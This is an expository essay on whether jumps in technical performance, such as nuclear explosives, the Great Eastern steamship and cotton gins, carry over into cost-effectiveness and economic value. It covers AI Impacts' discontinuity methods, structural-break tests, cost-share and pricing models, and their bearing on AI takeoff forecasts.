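# Do jumps in technical performance carry over into cost-effectiveness and economic value?

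## The question and the terms it needs

Most technologies improve gradually, but occasionally one makes decades or centuries of expected progress in a single step. The usual example is the atomic bomb. Explosives had gained power slowly for about a thousand years, and then in 1945 the energy in a kilogram of bomb rose several thousandfold. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about 7,000 years, according to *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). But the bomb was not clearly a cheaper source of explosive energy. On the study's rough figures, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $17,000 from an early atomic bomb, excluding development costs, and about $10,000 from TNT itself.

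Those two results raise the general question of whether a jump in a technical metric also appears in the cost per unit of performance and in the technology's value to its users. A jump *carries over* if the same event is also a discontinuity in a metric of cost or value. The people who first asked this question wanted to know about AI, but most of the evidence comes from older technologies such as ships, cotton gins and printing presses.

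### Jumps in level and changes of rate

"Jump" is an informal word for what AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a *discontinuity*, which is progress on a metric that arrives well before the past trend would have produced it. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the number it actually took. If the best machine had been gaining two units a year and next year's machine gains sixty, that is 30 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 29 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years *moderate* and one of 100 years or more *large*.

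A large number of years doesn't mean much on its own. If the earlier data are sparse or scattered, the trend line is partly a guess, and it isn't surprising when a new point lands a century off it. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity *robust* only if a researcher judged, without using a formula, that it clearly departed from a well-formed past trend. "At once" is also imprecise, as Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, acknowledged in AXRP's podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). If a gain came in many small steps over ten minutes, Grace would be content to read the metric every ten minutes and look for a jump between readings. The measure also fails when the starting value is zero. The first Xootr scooter took the world's stock of Xootr scooters from none to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood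 of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such beginnings separately.

The size of a jump in years also depends on how fast the metric was already improving, so a machine that improves two metrics by the same factor can be a larger jump on the slower one. A tenfold improvement is about 230 years of progress on a metric that had been growing by 1% a year, and about 24 years on one that had been growing by 10%.

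A jump lifts the level of a trend once, and progress may then return to its old pace. A *change of rate* is a lasting change in the pace, and it can happen without a notable jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the growth in land speed records went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, yet AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend across the whole series. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had both a jump and a change of rate. In 1987 a new compound raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress, and the pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. The two often occur together. In a quick count for *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found fifteen trends with a sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such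 change coincided with a discontinuity.

A change in the rate of growth can easily matter more for economic value than a sudden jump. AI Impacts estimates that shortly after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. At the new rate, production would grow about fivefold per century instead of about twofold, whether or not it jumped in any single decade.

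### What a metric leaves out

AI Impacts sorts metrics by how closely they track the purpose of an activity. A *feature metric*, such as the size of a ship or the brightness of a lamp, measures one desirable property other than the main purpose. A *performance proxy*, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, approximates the purpose but leaves out costs. A *value proxy*, such as the real price of books, approximates net value, taking costs into account. *Cost-effectiveness*, meaning useful output per unit of money spent, is a value proxy, but it is only well defined once the costs to be counted are specified. For example, an early atomic bomb is several times more expensive per unit of energy if the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed it, is spread over the few bombs that existed.

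Cotton shows how many measures a single machine can have. A gin pulls the seeds out of raw cotton so that the fibre is fit for making cloth. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists metrics that a better gin might improve, and five of them form a ladder:

| Metric | What it takes in that the metric above it misses |
|---|---|
| Cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions | (starting point) |
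| Cotton that users clean per day | Breakdowns, dirty cotton, idle hours |
| Cotton that users clean per worker per day | The labour needed to run the machine |
| The same, adjusted for the quality of cotton and workers | Torn fibre, scarce skills |
| Cost of producing one dollar's worth of cleaned cotton | Wages, machines, raw material, and the price the cotton fetches |

The top row is close to a feature metric, because it measures cleaning in a laboratory, which is not what people grow cotton for. Cotton per worker per day is a performance proxy, and the bottom row is a value proxy. A gin could be far ahead of its time in the top row but unremarkable in the bottom one. This can happen simply because the gin improves only one part of the total cost. In an invented example, removing the seeds makes up a fifth of the total cost of cleaned cotton. That fifth is the step's *cost share*, the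 fraction of a product's total cost that comes from the step the new technology improves. A gin that cuts the cost of that step by 90% would cut the cost of the cotton by 18%, and even a gin that removed the seeds for free would cut it by only 20%.

Having so many metrics to choose from is also a danger. Grace told AXRP that it is hard to rule out a discontinuity altogether, because someone who finds no jump in pages printed per day can always suspect one in a nearby measure. It is just as easy to manufacture a jump. AI Impacts jokingly gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one grocery, over the period when Grace's household discovered that this grocery had the cheapest seltzer. Such jumps appear largely because the metric is narrow. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar to be jumpier for Xootr scooters than for scooters of any make, and jumpier for scooters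 than for transport in general. In a fair test of whether jumps carry over, researchers have to choose the metric before looking for a jump, based on what people wanted from the technology.

### From performance to value

Between a technical result and its effect on the world there are several steps:

1. technical performance, such as energy per kilogram;
2. the cost of a unit of that performance;
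3. the price that buyers pay;
4. the value to users, which is what the technology lets them do, less what it costs them;
5. the effect on the economy as a whole.

A jump can disappear between any two of these, and a jump can also appear where there was none before.

The atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power but not in cost-effectiveness, because the cost of making a bomb rose about as steeply as its power. The opposite can also happen, when a small technical gain causes a jump in cost-effectiveness by removing a whole category of expense. For example, a ship whose range increases slightly each year will eventually be able to skip a refuelling port, which removes the entire cost of that stop at once.

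A seller's costs can fall long before its prices do. A firm that alone holds a much cheaper process can keep charging nearly what its rivals charge and take the difference as profit, so the jump is real but buyers gain almost nothing from it. If a competitor learns the process years later, the price may collapse without any new invention, and price data would then date the jump to the wrong year.

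Whether a price is worth paying depends on what the buyer wants to do. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, when the fastest ships needed more than a week to cross. For short messages, this jump equaled about two thousand years of progress at the previous rate. But Grace calculated that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable didn't help anyone sending a long report. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noticed while working on AI Impacts' cases that the first version of a technology almost always has very low practical value.

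Conversely, steady technical progress might cause a sudden change in value when it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve smoothly for generations until one can reach the next island, but doubts that this happens often. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, gunmakers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The resulting guns would be much better but also much more expensive, so the jump in bullet speed would not bring a jump in value net of cost.

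The last step is from users to the economy. Economic historians often measure an invention's effect on the economy by its *social saving*, which is the extra cost of doing the same work with the best available alternative technology. Even an impressive invention can have a small social saving if the alternative is nearly as good or the work is a small part of the economy. Gradual improvement could conceivably have a sudden effect on the economy, if a new method passes the break-even point for many users in the same year and they all switch. Copies of software cost almost nothing, which could make this more likely for software. AI Impacts thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, because a new audio player, for example, mostly replaces a slightly worse one already on the same machines. On that view, cheap copying can amplify an existing jump but does not easily create one.

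### Where the question comes from

Grace (2015) set out the research programme in a blog post of 9 January 2015, using nuclear weapons as the leading case and asking whether AI might advance in the same way. Two days later, in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace asked why anyone should judge explosives by weight, and wrote that energy per dollar might be the better measure "if the goal was to explode things cheaply, rather than lightly." AI Impacts then gathered about ninety suggestions for more cases, some through bounties of $50 to $500 each, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. By 2020 it had examined 38 trends. It chose them because they looked likely to contain jumps, so they are more useful for studying what jumps are like than for estimating how common they are.

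AI forecasters care about this question for two reasons. First, the answer affects how much warning they can expect. Extrapolating from test scores, or from the pace at which machines replace workers, makes sense if progress is gradual, but Grace noted that such indicators are much less informative if it is abrupt. Second, the consequences people worry about most, such as one company or country suddenly gaining a decisive advantage, depend on what AI can accomplish in the world, while most of the available data measure technical performance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI actually automates. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, separates the score a model reaches from the spending needed to reach a fixed score, and sees some reason to think that new models make their largest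 gains where spending is high. If so, a leap in the best score need not bring an equal fall in the cost of work that older models could already do.

In the post on cost-effectiveness, Grace also guessed that the closer a metric is to what people actually want from a technology, the more smoothly it will improve. This is the conjecture that most needs testing. One proposed reason is that people search hard for improvements in the things they care about, and usually find plenty of small ones. For explosives, Grace listed measures increasingly close to what people want: energy per dollar, destruction per dollar, the effect on the chance of winning the war, and the effect on the national interest.

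Grace immediately named the atomic bomb as a possible exception. One atomic bomb needs one plane, whereas delivering the same energy in small bombs takes a great many, and the planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. The jump in energy per kilogram did not appear in energy per dollar, but it might if the cost of delivery were included. That would count against the conjecture, because an air force cares more about the cost of destroying a target than about the cost of the explosive.

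If Grace is right, the same event should usually be fewer years ahead of trend on a value proxy than on a feature metric, and smooth technical progress should rarely produce large jumps in value. Five years later, Grace had only three value proxies to check this against. None of them contained a discontinuity, but Grace cautioned that they were particularly hard to measure, so jumps could have gone unnoticed. For the cost of explosives before 1945, the price record was too sparse to draw a trend.

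## How jumps are found in trend data

To tell whether a jump carried over, a researcher needs both a performance series and a cost or value series. The cost series is usually worse, so a jump may seem not to have carried over when in fact nobody recorded the prices.

### Counting in years

AI Impacts starts with a technology that someone has suggested, looks for metrics it might have affected, and keeps those with usable data. For each data point, a researcher works out how fast the metric had been improving until then. This past rate is the average rate between the previous data point and an earlier one that marks the start of the current trend, not the slope of a line of best fit. The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and in doubtful cases they lean towards exponential.

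Suppose a metric stood at 600 units and was gaining two units a year, and a new machine reached 800 five years later. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

On an exponential trend, a year of progress is a percentage and not a fixed amount. If the new value is F times the old one, and the metric had been growing by a fraction g each year, then

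size in years = ln(F) / ln(1 + g) − years elapsed.

Going from 600 to 800 makes F equal to 1.33. Two units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of one percent a year. At that rate the formula gives 86 years, or 81 after subtracting the five that passed. Assuming exponential rather than linear growth therefore lowers the result by 14 years in this case, and by far more for bigger jumps.

Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, it records no discontinuity when a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress in a day, even though users would certainly notice the sudden improvement.

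When figures are uncertain, AI Impacts enters the highest value it is confident of at each date. For example, it enters a 1909 record of between 10 and 12 as 10, which can inflate the next jump. It dates progress made at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015 to 2015, which can shrink the jump at that point because more years have elapsed. It does not score points with fewer than two predecessors, since there is no trend to compare them with.

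Finally, a researcher judges whether the jump is robust. In 1986 a new ceramic superconductor was 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, but Grace did not count the jump as robust because earlier records had been uneven. The 1987 compound was 140 years ahead, too far for uneven records to explain. A large enough jump can be robust even when the trend has very few data points. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13 when the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, far above any plausible line through the earlier points.

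These judgements removed 48 of the 63 events that the arithmetic had flagged. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

### The same ship on three curves

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858 and a commercial failure, shows how much finding a jump depends on the fitted curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no continuous record of the world's largest ships, so it used the British Royal Navy's largest warships. They are a reasonable substitute. Three years before the launch, the world's largest ship, the liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship, so the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper than the naval one.

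The record tonnage for naval ships rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. These figures use an old measure of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. If naval tonnage was growing exponentially, the ship was 416 years ahead of its time. On a straight line through the same two end points, it was nearly 1,800 years ahead.

But neither curve fits the naval data well, because the growth was speeding up. A hyperbola fits better. If T is tonnage, 1/T³ falls along a roughly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, where T would be infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of this curve. In displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside), it was 407 years ahead of the exponential and 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

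The 11-year figure doesn't show that the ship was close to the trend, because the curve reaches infinity in 1869 and nothing launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it. A ship a thousand times larger would also have counted as 11 years early. The curve failed soon afterwards, as any curve that reaches infinity must. But it fits the period before 1858 better than the exponential does, and all eleven of the Navy's own tonnage jumps of ten years or more disappear when measured against it.

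One way around the problem is to measure how long other ships took to catch up. Nuño Sempere did this in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and found that no passenger ship was longer until 1899, 41 years later. This method needs no fitted curve, but it depends on what happened after the event, and shipowners who had watched the *Great Eastern* lose money may have been reluctant to build another ship that size. The ratio of sizes doesn't depend on a curve either. The ship had about six times the tonnage of the largest warship, a ratio that is useful to report alongside any figure in years.

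For quantities that fall, the choice of curve has the opposite effect, and a straight-line trend can make jumps look smaller. Sempere also studied the record time for a journey around the world. On a straight-line trend, the aircraft record of 1931 was 11 years ahead and Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was only one year ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where halving the time always counts the same, they were 40.5 and 27.5 years ahead. The straight line would eventually predict negative journey times. Costs also fall and can't go below zero, so a trend in cost is better measured in percentages.

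### Gaps, records and fresh starts

Sparse data can create apparent jumps as well as hide real ones. In *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, Park and Magee (2016) reviewed the management literature on breakthroughs in industries such as cement, glass and airlines. They concluded that none of it had demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. They noted that in a fast-improving field, a large leap between two data points may only mean that the points in between are missing. For example, a metric that improves 40% a year grows more than fivefold over a five-year gap in the record.

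Counting in years guards against this mistake because it subtracts the five years. It doesn't help when the missing points would have shown that progress had already sped up, or when the points are too far apart. AI Impacts had roughly one figure per century for book production, and Grace remarked that such a series will sometimes be a hundred years ahead of its trend even if nothing remarkable happened.

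Many of the performance series contain only records. AI Impacts, for instance, kept only the ships in the naval data that were the largest so far. A record can never fall, so the series leaves out the ordinary ups and downs that would show how unusual a new point is. Long flat stretches also lower the past rate of progress, which makes small steps look large. The height record for structures rose by 155 metres in the eleven thousand years up to Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or 1.4 centimetres a year. The Washington Monument beat the cathedral by 9 metres in 1884. At that rate, 9 metres is about 680 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years that had passed leaves about a century, so a monument only 6% taller than the old record counts as a large discontinuity, though not a robust one.

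Researchers also have to decide when a trend has changed. AI Impacts generally keeps the old trend after one fast data point, but after two in a row it starts a new trend at the third. If a metric gains one unit a year for a century and then twenty units a year permanently, the first fast year counts as a discontinuity of 19 years. The second counts as one of about 16, because including the first fast year barely raises the average past rate. The third year is on trend. This method therefore records a lasting change of rate as two moderate jumps, which may account for some of the overlap that Grace noticed between changes of rate and discontinuities.

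Whether the land speed record contains jumps also depends on the trend it is compared with. It has no notable jump relative to the average over the whole series, but Grace reports several moderate ones if one expects short-term trends to continue.

### Measuring a jump against the noise

There is also a way to calculate how far a jump stands out from an erratic series, instead of judging it by eye. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

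log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise.

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and the noise has a standard deviation of K. In an ordinary regression, one year's deviation from the trend line doesn't help predict the next year's. In a random walk, every shock permanently changes the level, so forecasts start from the latest value instead of a fitted line. AI Impacts also measures progress from the last data point. Its method and the random walk give the same estimate of the past rate, because the average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last values.

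If a forecaster has observed m yearly steps and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m), which is K²(1 + 1/m) for one year ahead. The 1 comes from noise in the forecast year, and the 1/m from not knowing the true drift.

Suppose that log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year, or about 10%, and then cost falls threefold in a single year. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, which is 11 years of progress in one, or a ten-year jump. The surprising part is 1.10 − 0.10 = 1.00. With ten past steps the standard deviation of the forecast is 1.05 times K, which leads to very different verdicts:

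| Yearly noise, K | Size in years | Standard deviations from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.9 |

When K has to be estimated from the same ten steps, the fall should be compared with Student's t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty. By that standard, so deep a fall would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand years in the steadier technology and roughly once in twenty years in the erratic one.

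The steadier case is close to real solar modules, whose cost fell by about 10% a year with a K of 0.15. K was higher for computer memory (0.38) and DNA sequencing (0.83), but both were improving much faster. Across their data, Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. By this formula, a technology that improves by 10% a year would normally have a K of about 0.1, so one standard deviation of noise equals about a year of normal progress. A ten-year jump should then stand out clearly in good yearly data.

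To test the model, they made 6,391 forecasts from the cost histories of 53 technologies, using only data from before each forecast date, and compared them with actual costs up to 20 years later. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. But squared errors were about twice as large as predicted by the simplest version, in which each year's noise is independent of the last. A version in which a good year tends to be followed by another good year, with a correlation parameter of 0.63, was consistent with the errors. This correction hardly matters for a jump within a single year, but it raises the variance of a ten-year forecast based on ten past annual changes by more than three quarters.

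Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails, meaning extreme surprises more often than a normal distribution would produce. They do see several breaks in their cost data, but the breaks are not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. This is some evidence that big jumps in cost are unusual. It is weaker evidence that they never happen, because many series have only 15 or 20 points, and the researchers chose them mainly because the data were available, then dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement. An event that happens to a technology once in a century could easily be missing from the data.

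### Tests for a change of rate

The random-walk calculation tests one new point against a fixed drift. To find out whether the drift has changed, economists use structural-break tests. The simplest is the Chow test, which fits one line to the data before a given date and another to the data after it, then checks whether the two lines fit better than a single line by more than chance would likely explain.

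When testing for a jump at a single date, the researcher has to choose the date using information from outside the data, such as the year an invention went on sale. Even then, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date (Boldea and Hall, 2025, *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*). If the researcher picks the date by looking for the bend in the graph, the usual significance thresholds no longer apply, because the most break-like date in any noisy series will look fairly convincing. The solution is to run the test at every admissible date, take the largest result, and compare it with the largest result that chance would produce. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace this method from Richard Quandt in 1960 to Donald Andrews in 1993.

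Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this to several breaks. Their procedure tests the hypothesis of no break against at least one, then one against two, and so on, usually up to five. This matters for technology because a burst of fast progress followed by a return to the old pace is two breaks, and Casini and Perron note that a test for a single break has trouble detecting this pattern.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recently applied these tests to a small set of frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. It checked for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The rate of change in efficiency with experimental computing shifted clearly at GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. When the researchers plotted efficiency against a general index of capability, only 0.3% of simulated series without a break produced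 so strong a result. A second metric, the performance multiplier, showed its strongest sign of a break on the same date, but 12% of simulated series without a break produced a result as strong, so the researchers kept a single trend for this metric. The second trend may not have changed, or it may have changed too little to detect with so few models.

Break tests need data on both sides of a possible break. Analysts usually exclude about 15% of the series at each end, so in a series of twenty yearly prices the tests cannot detect a change in the last three years. The tests can also indicate a broken trend when the series is really a random walk, since accumulated shocks produce long drifts that look like new slopes. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews three main advances, one of which is telling random walks from broken trends. Confusing the two is a real concern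 for costs, which behaved like a random walk in Farmer and Lafond's tests.

The third limit is that a test can find a significant break where there was no sudden change. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that with enough data a break test will find a break in any smoothly accelerating trend, and will date it to a time when nothing in particular happened. The naval tonnage series, which sped up for two centuries, is the kind of trend that would produce such a break. So a break test can establish that the pace changed, but historical evidence is needed to show that an invention caused the change.

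### Why costs are harder to test

All these methods work best on a long series of regular, comparable figures. Cost and value series are rarely like that, and most of their defects make jumps harder to see.

The most obvious problem is that there are few early prices. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows how large a jump this can hide. Suppose a good's price fell by 10% a year for fifty years, with typical noise, and the next surviving price is from fifty years later. With the correlation they found between one year and the next, the standard deviation of the forecast is about 14 years of normal progress. A 25-year jump would be less than two standard deviations from the forecast, so no careful researcher would call it robust. Jumps are even harder to detect in slow trends. If the price fell by 1% a year, the same fit would make the noise nearly three times as large when measured in years of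 progress, and even a 70-year jump could go unnoticed.

It is also often unclear which costs belong in the series. The price of a solar module leaves out installation, interest and storage, and Farmer and Lafond note that the full cost of solar electricity has fallen more slowly than the price of modules. The product may also change. A television from 1980 is a different product from one made in 1950, and coal power became more expensive partly because it became cleaner and safer. Farmer and Lafond could not correct for such changes without losing most of their data. Official price indices have a similar problem with new goods.

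Slow adoption can also hide a jump. Suppose a new method costs a third as much as the old one, and a tenth of the original users switch to it each year. If neither method's own cost changes in the meantime, the average cost that users pay falls by 7% in the first year and by 17% in the tenth. Compared with a past trend of 10% a year, none of these declines is a jump, even though the cost of the cheapest available method fell by two-thirds at once.

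Averaging over time has a similar effect, even over a single year. Suppose the sudden part of the threefold fall in the earlier example happens in the middle of a year. A record of yearly averages would show a drop of 37% in that year and 52% in the next. At the old rate, these are jumps of about four and six years, both below the ten-year threshold. Farmer and Lafond point out that such averaging can produce correlation between one year's change and the next, so some of the correlation in their data may come from how people recorded the costs. Averaging over decades can make a jump look like a mild change of rate.

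Together these problems bias the comparison between performance and value. Performance series often record the best machine on the day it appears, while cost series often average over many users and months, so a jump that carried over completely would still look sharper in the performance series. The robustness rule adds to the bias, because a jump counts as robust only if it follows a well-formed trend, and a series with a handful of early prices doesn't have one. A count of robust discontinuities would therefore be lower for value metrics than for performance metrics even if the underlying jumps were equally common. The fairest check is to follow one event through both series, using performance figures from the same dates as the prices and averaged in the same way, and see whether the jump in performance is still visible.

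## Theory: why a jump shrinks or grows between performance and value

Even with perfect price records, a jump in performance would seldom match the jump in value that follows it. The difference depends on when people invest, how hard they search for improvements, how much of the total cost the improved step makes up, how sellers set prices, and whether users need some minimum level of performance. To compare these effects, suppose the useful output people get for a dollar has been growing by 2% a year. On that trend, a ten-year jump is a 22% improvement, and a hundred-year jump is roughly a sevenfold improvement.

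### When people invest

One reason to expect smooth progress in cost-effectiveness is that people tend to start using a method at about the time it becomes worth the money. Grace imagines a range of possible projects, all getting slightly cheaper every year. A project that is a great deal this year was already a good deal last year, so someone would have done it then. In this model, a new technology can suddenly perform much better only if it is also very expensive.

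Suppose the cost of a new method falls by 10% a year relative to the old one, and users reconsider their choice once a year. If the new method was still slightly too expensive last year, it now costs at least 90% as much as the old one, so switching gives users at most 11% more for their money, a jump of about five years. But if nobody thinks of the new method until 20 years after it first became cheaper than the old one, it will cost only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, as much. Users then get eight times as much for their money at once, a jump of 106 years. Even a two-year delay produces a ten-year jump, so people have to be very alert for this mechanism to keep progress smooth.

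Racing cars seem to fit the model. Turbojets can in principle drive a car much faster than internal combustion engines can, but the first turbojet cars to beat internal combustion cars were only slightly faster, and their lead grew later. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guesses that people introduce a technology as soon as they can make it work at all.

For this to happen, a weak early version has to be possible. Physics sometimes rules one out, as with the atomic bomb, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A minimum size also affects how much people spend. Grace compares this to toothpaste. If a shop sells it only in large buckets, a bucket may be well worth buying, because the alternative is no toothpaste. Once the shop also sells small tubes, the same bucket is probably a bad deal. A technology that only comes in a large and expensive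 form can attract an enormous investment all at once, whereas people would have built up a divisible one in stages.

Permission to use a technology can also come late. In an online debate about how abruptly AI will change the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for smooth progress but made an exception for this case. He thinks a very sudden acceleration is likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are not allowed to, and then one day change their minds.

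A late discovery doesn't always improve cost-effectiveness right away, because buyers in a hurry may pay extra to get it sooner. If a new method is eight times as cost-effective as the old one, someone who needs it urgently can pay up to eight times the necessary cost and still do no worse than with the old method. If they pay the full eight times, performance jumps but cost-effectiveness stays flat until the urgency passes. Grace suggests this as one possible reason the first atomic bombs cost about as much per unit of energy as TNT.

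### How hard people search

Grace's conjecture that valued metrics improve smoothly assumes that people who search hard will find plenty of small improvements. A tenfold gain in output per dollar from a single discovery is a jump of 116 years of progress, but if the same gain comes from fifty equal improvements, each adds 4.7%, or a little over two years. Even if four of them arrived in the same year, the metric would be only about eight years ahead of its trend.

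Past effort also limits how far one newcomer can move a field. Suppose performance rises by a fixed percentage every time total research spending to date doubles, and this total has been growing by 10% a year. A laboratory that spends nine times the existing total in one year raises it tenfold, which would otherwise have taken 24 years. In a field where the existing total is a hundred times larger, the same spending would add only 9%, which is less than a year of progress.

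Christiano thinks AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. Even so, the jump was only a few years of progress. Christiano would expect more abrupt progress if AI research had spent $100 billion in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

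A metric that nobody has tried to improve can jump easily. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines a company that designs better and better products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. This could only happen in a company that had neglected an obvious way to make money.

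New technologies also start at a high level on some metrics that had no earlier trend. The first aeroplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts argues that such metrics are seldom important, because a sudden large gain in something that mattered should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already trying to improve, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have examined such broad measures properly. But the argument suggests a useful check on any jump in a new metric, which is whether an older, broader metric jumped too.

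There may also be no small improvements to find. If the only available discovery is a large one, more searchers will find it sooner, but the jump will be just as large.

### How much of the cost the improved step makes up

If the improved step has a cost share of s and becomes k times cheaper, then

new cost / old cost = 1 − s + s/k.

The first part, 1 − s, is the cost of all the other steps, and s/k is what remains of the improved one. Suppose the step becomes a hundred times cheaper, so that k is 100. If the technical metric had also been improving by 2% a year, this is a technical jump of 233 years. How much of it carries over to the cost of the product depends on s:

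| Cost share of the improved step | Factor by which total cost falls | Jump in cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.0 | 35 years |
| 80% | 4.8 | 79 years |
| 95% | 16.8 | 142 years |
| 100% | 100 | 233 years |

If the step makes up less than about 18% of the cost, no improvement to it can produce a ten-year jump on this trend, because even making it free would save too little. Improving a step also reduces its share of the cost, which leaves less to gain from improving it again. A step that made up 95% of the old cost makes up only 16% of the new one after a hundredfold improvement. A second hundredfold improvement would be worth nine years of progress on the trend, compared with 142 for the first.

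The cost of the product falls by a smaller factor than the cost of the step, but the jump can still be larger when measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the technical metric had been improving by 10% a year, while output per dollar for the finished product had been growing by 0.2% a year. A hundredfold technical improvement is then a jump of 48 years. If it cuts the cost of the step by the same factor, and the step made up 20% of the product's total cost, the total falls 1.25-fold, which is a jump of 110 years.

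The formula also applies to time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who debated Christiano and has long warned that AI could transform the world abruptly, used vaccines as an example. He saw little benefit in designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. If approval takes three years, designing the vaccine 24 times faster shortens the total wait by less than 0.1%.

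All this assumes other costs stay the same. A machine that speeds up one step may also need less floor space or make a later step unnecessary, in which case more of the jump carries over than we would predict from the original cost share. Book prices after the invention of printing are a natural test of the formula, since a press makes copying cheaper but the printer still has to buy paper.

### How sellers set prices

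A lower cost of production helps buyers only if the seller lowers the price. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) distinguishes two kinds of cost-saving invention. An invention is *drastic* if an inventor with exclusive control of it would choose to charge less than the old cost of production. It is *non-drastic* if the inventor would like to charge more than that but can't, because customers would go back to the old producers.

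Suppose buyers want Q units of a good when the price is P = 100 − Q. Several firms make the good at a cost of 60 per unit, and competition keeps the price at 60, so they sell 40 units. Then one firm finds a cheaper process and keeps it secret. If its new cost is c per unit, its most profitable price without rivals would be (100 + c)/2.

If the new cost is 30, the inventor's most profitable price is 65. The other firms can still sell at 60, so the inventor charges just under 60. Its cost has halved, a jump of 35 years, but the price barely changes. If the new cost is 10, the most profitable price is 55, which the old producers can't match, so the invention is drastic. Even then, a sixfold fall in cost, or a jump of 90 years, lowers the price by only 8%, or about four years. An invention in this market is drastic only if it brings the cost below 20, so the cost has to fall more than threefold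 before buyers gain anything.

With a cost of 10, the inventor earns 2,025. Buyers gain about 210, measured as the increase in the difference between what the good is worth to them and what they pay. Price data would therefore miss about nine tenths of the new value. If every firm later learns the process and competition drives the price from 55 to 10, price data will show a jump of 86 years even though nothing new has been invented.

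Profits can be just as misleading. After competition has driven the price down to 10, sellers earn nothing above cost, but buyers are 3,250 better off than at the original price of 60. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed betting on future income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, Yudkowsky objected that competing sellers might earn much less than the value they produced, and that better technology might do little to change that.

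The market for AI chips has some of the features of Arrow's non-drastic case. In 2021 Christiano estimated the markup on Nvidia's graphics processors at about tenfold and attributed it to the size of Nvidia's lead over its rivals. Such a lead can greatly reduce the cost of producing computing power without reducing its price as much. Prices follow costs more closely when rivals can copy an invention quickly, and the gap between cost and price doesn't arise when the inventor is also the user.

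### Whether users need a minimum

Smooth technical progress can also produce a jump in value when it crosses a threshold, such as the range an aircraft needs to cross an ocean. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hypothetical AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. The rate of progress stays the same, but the rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

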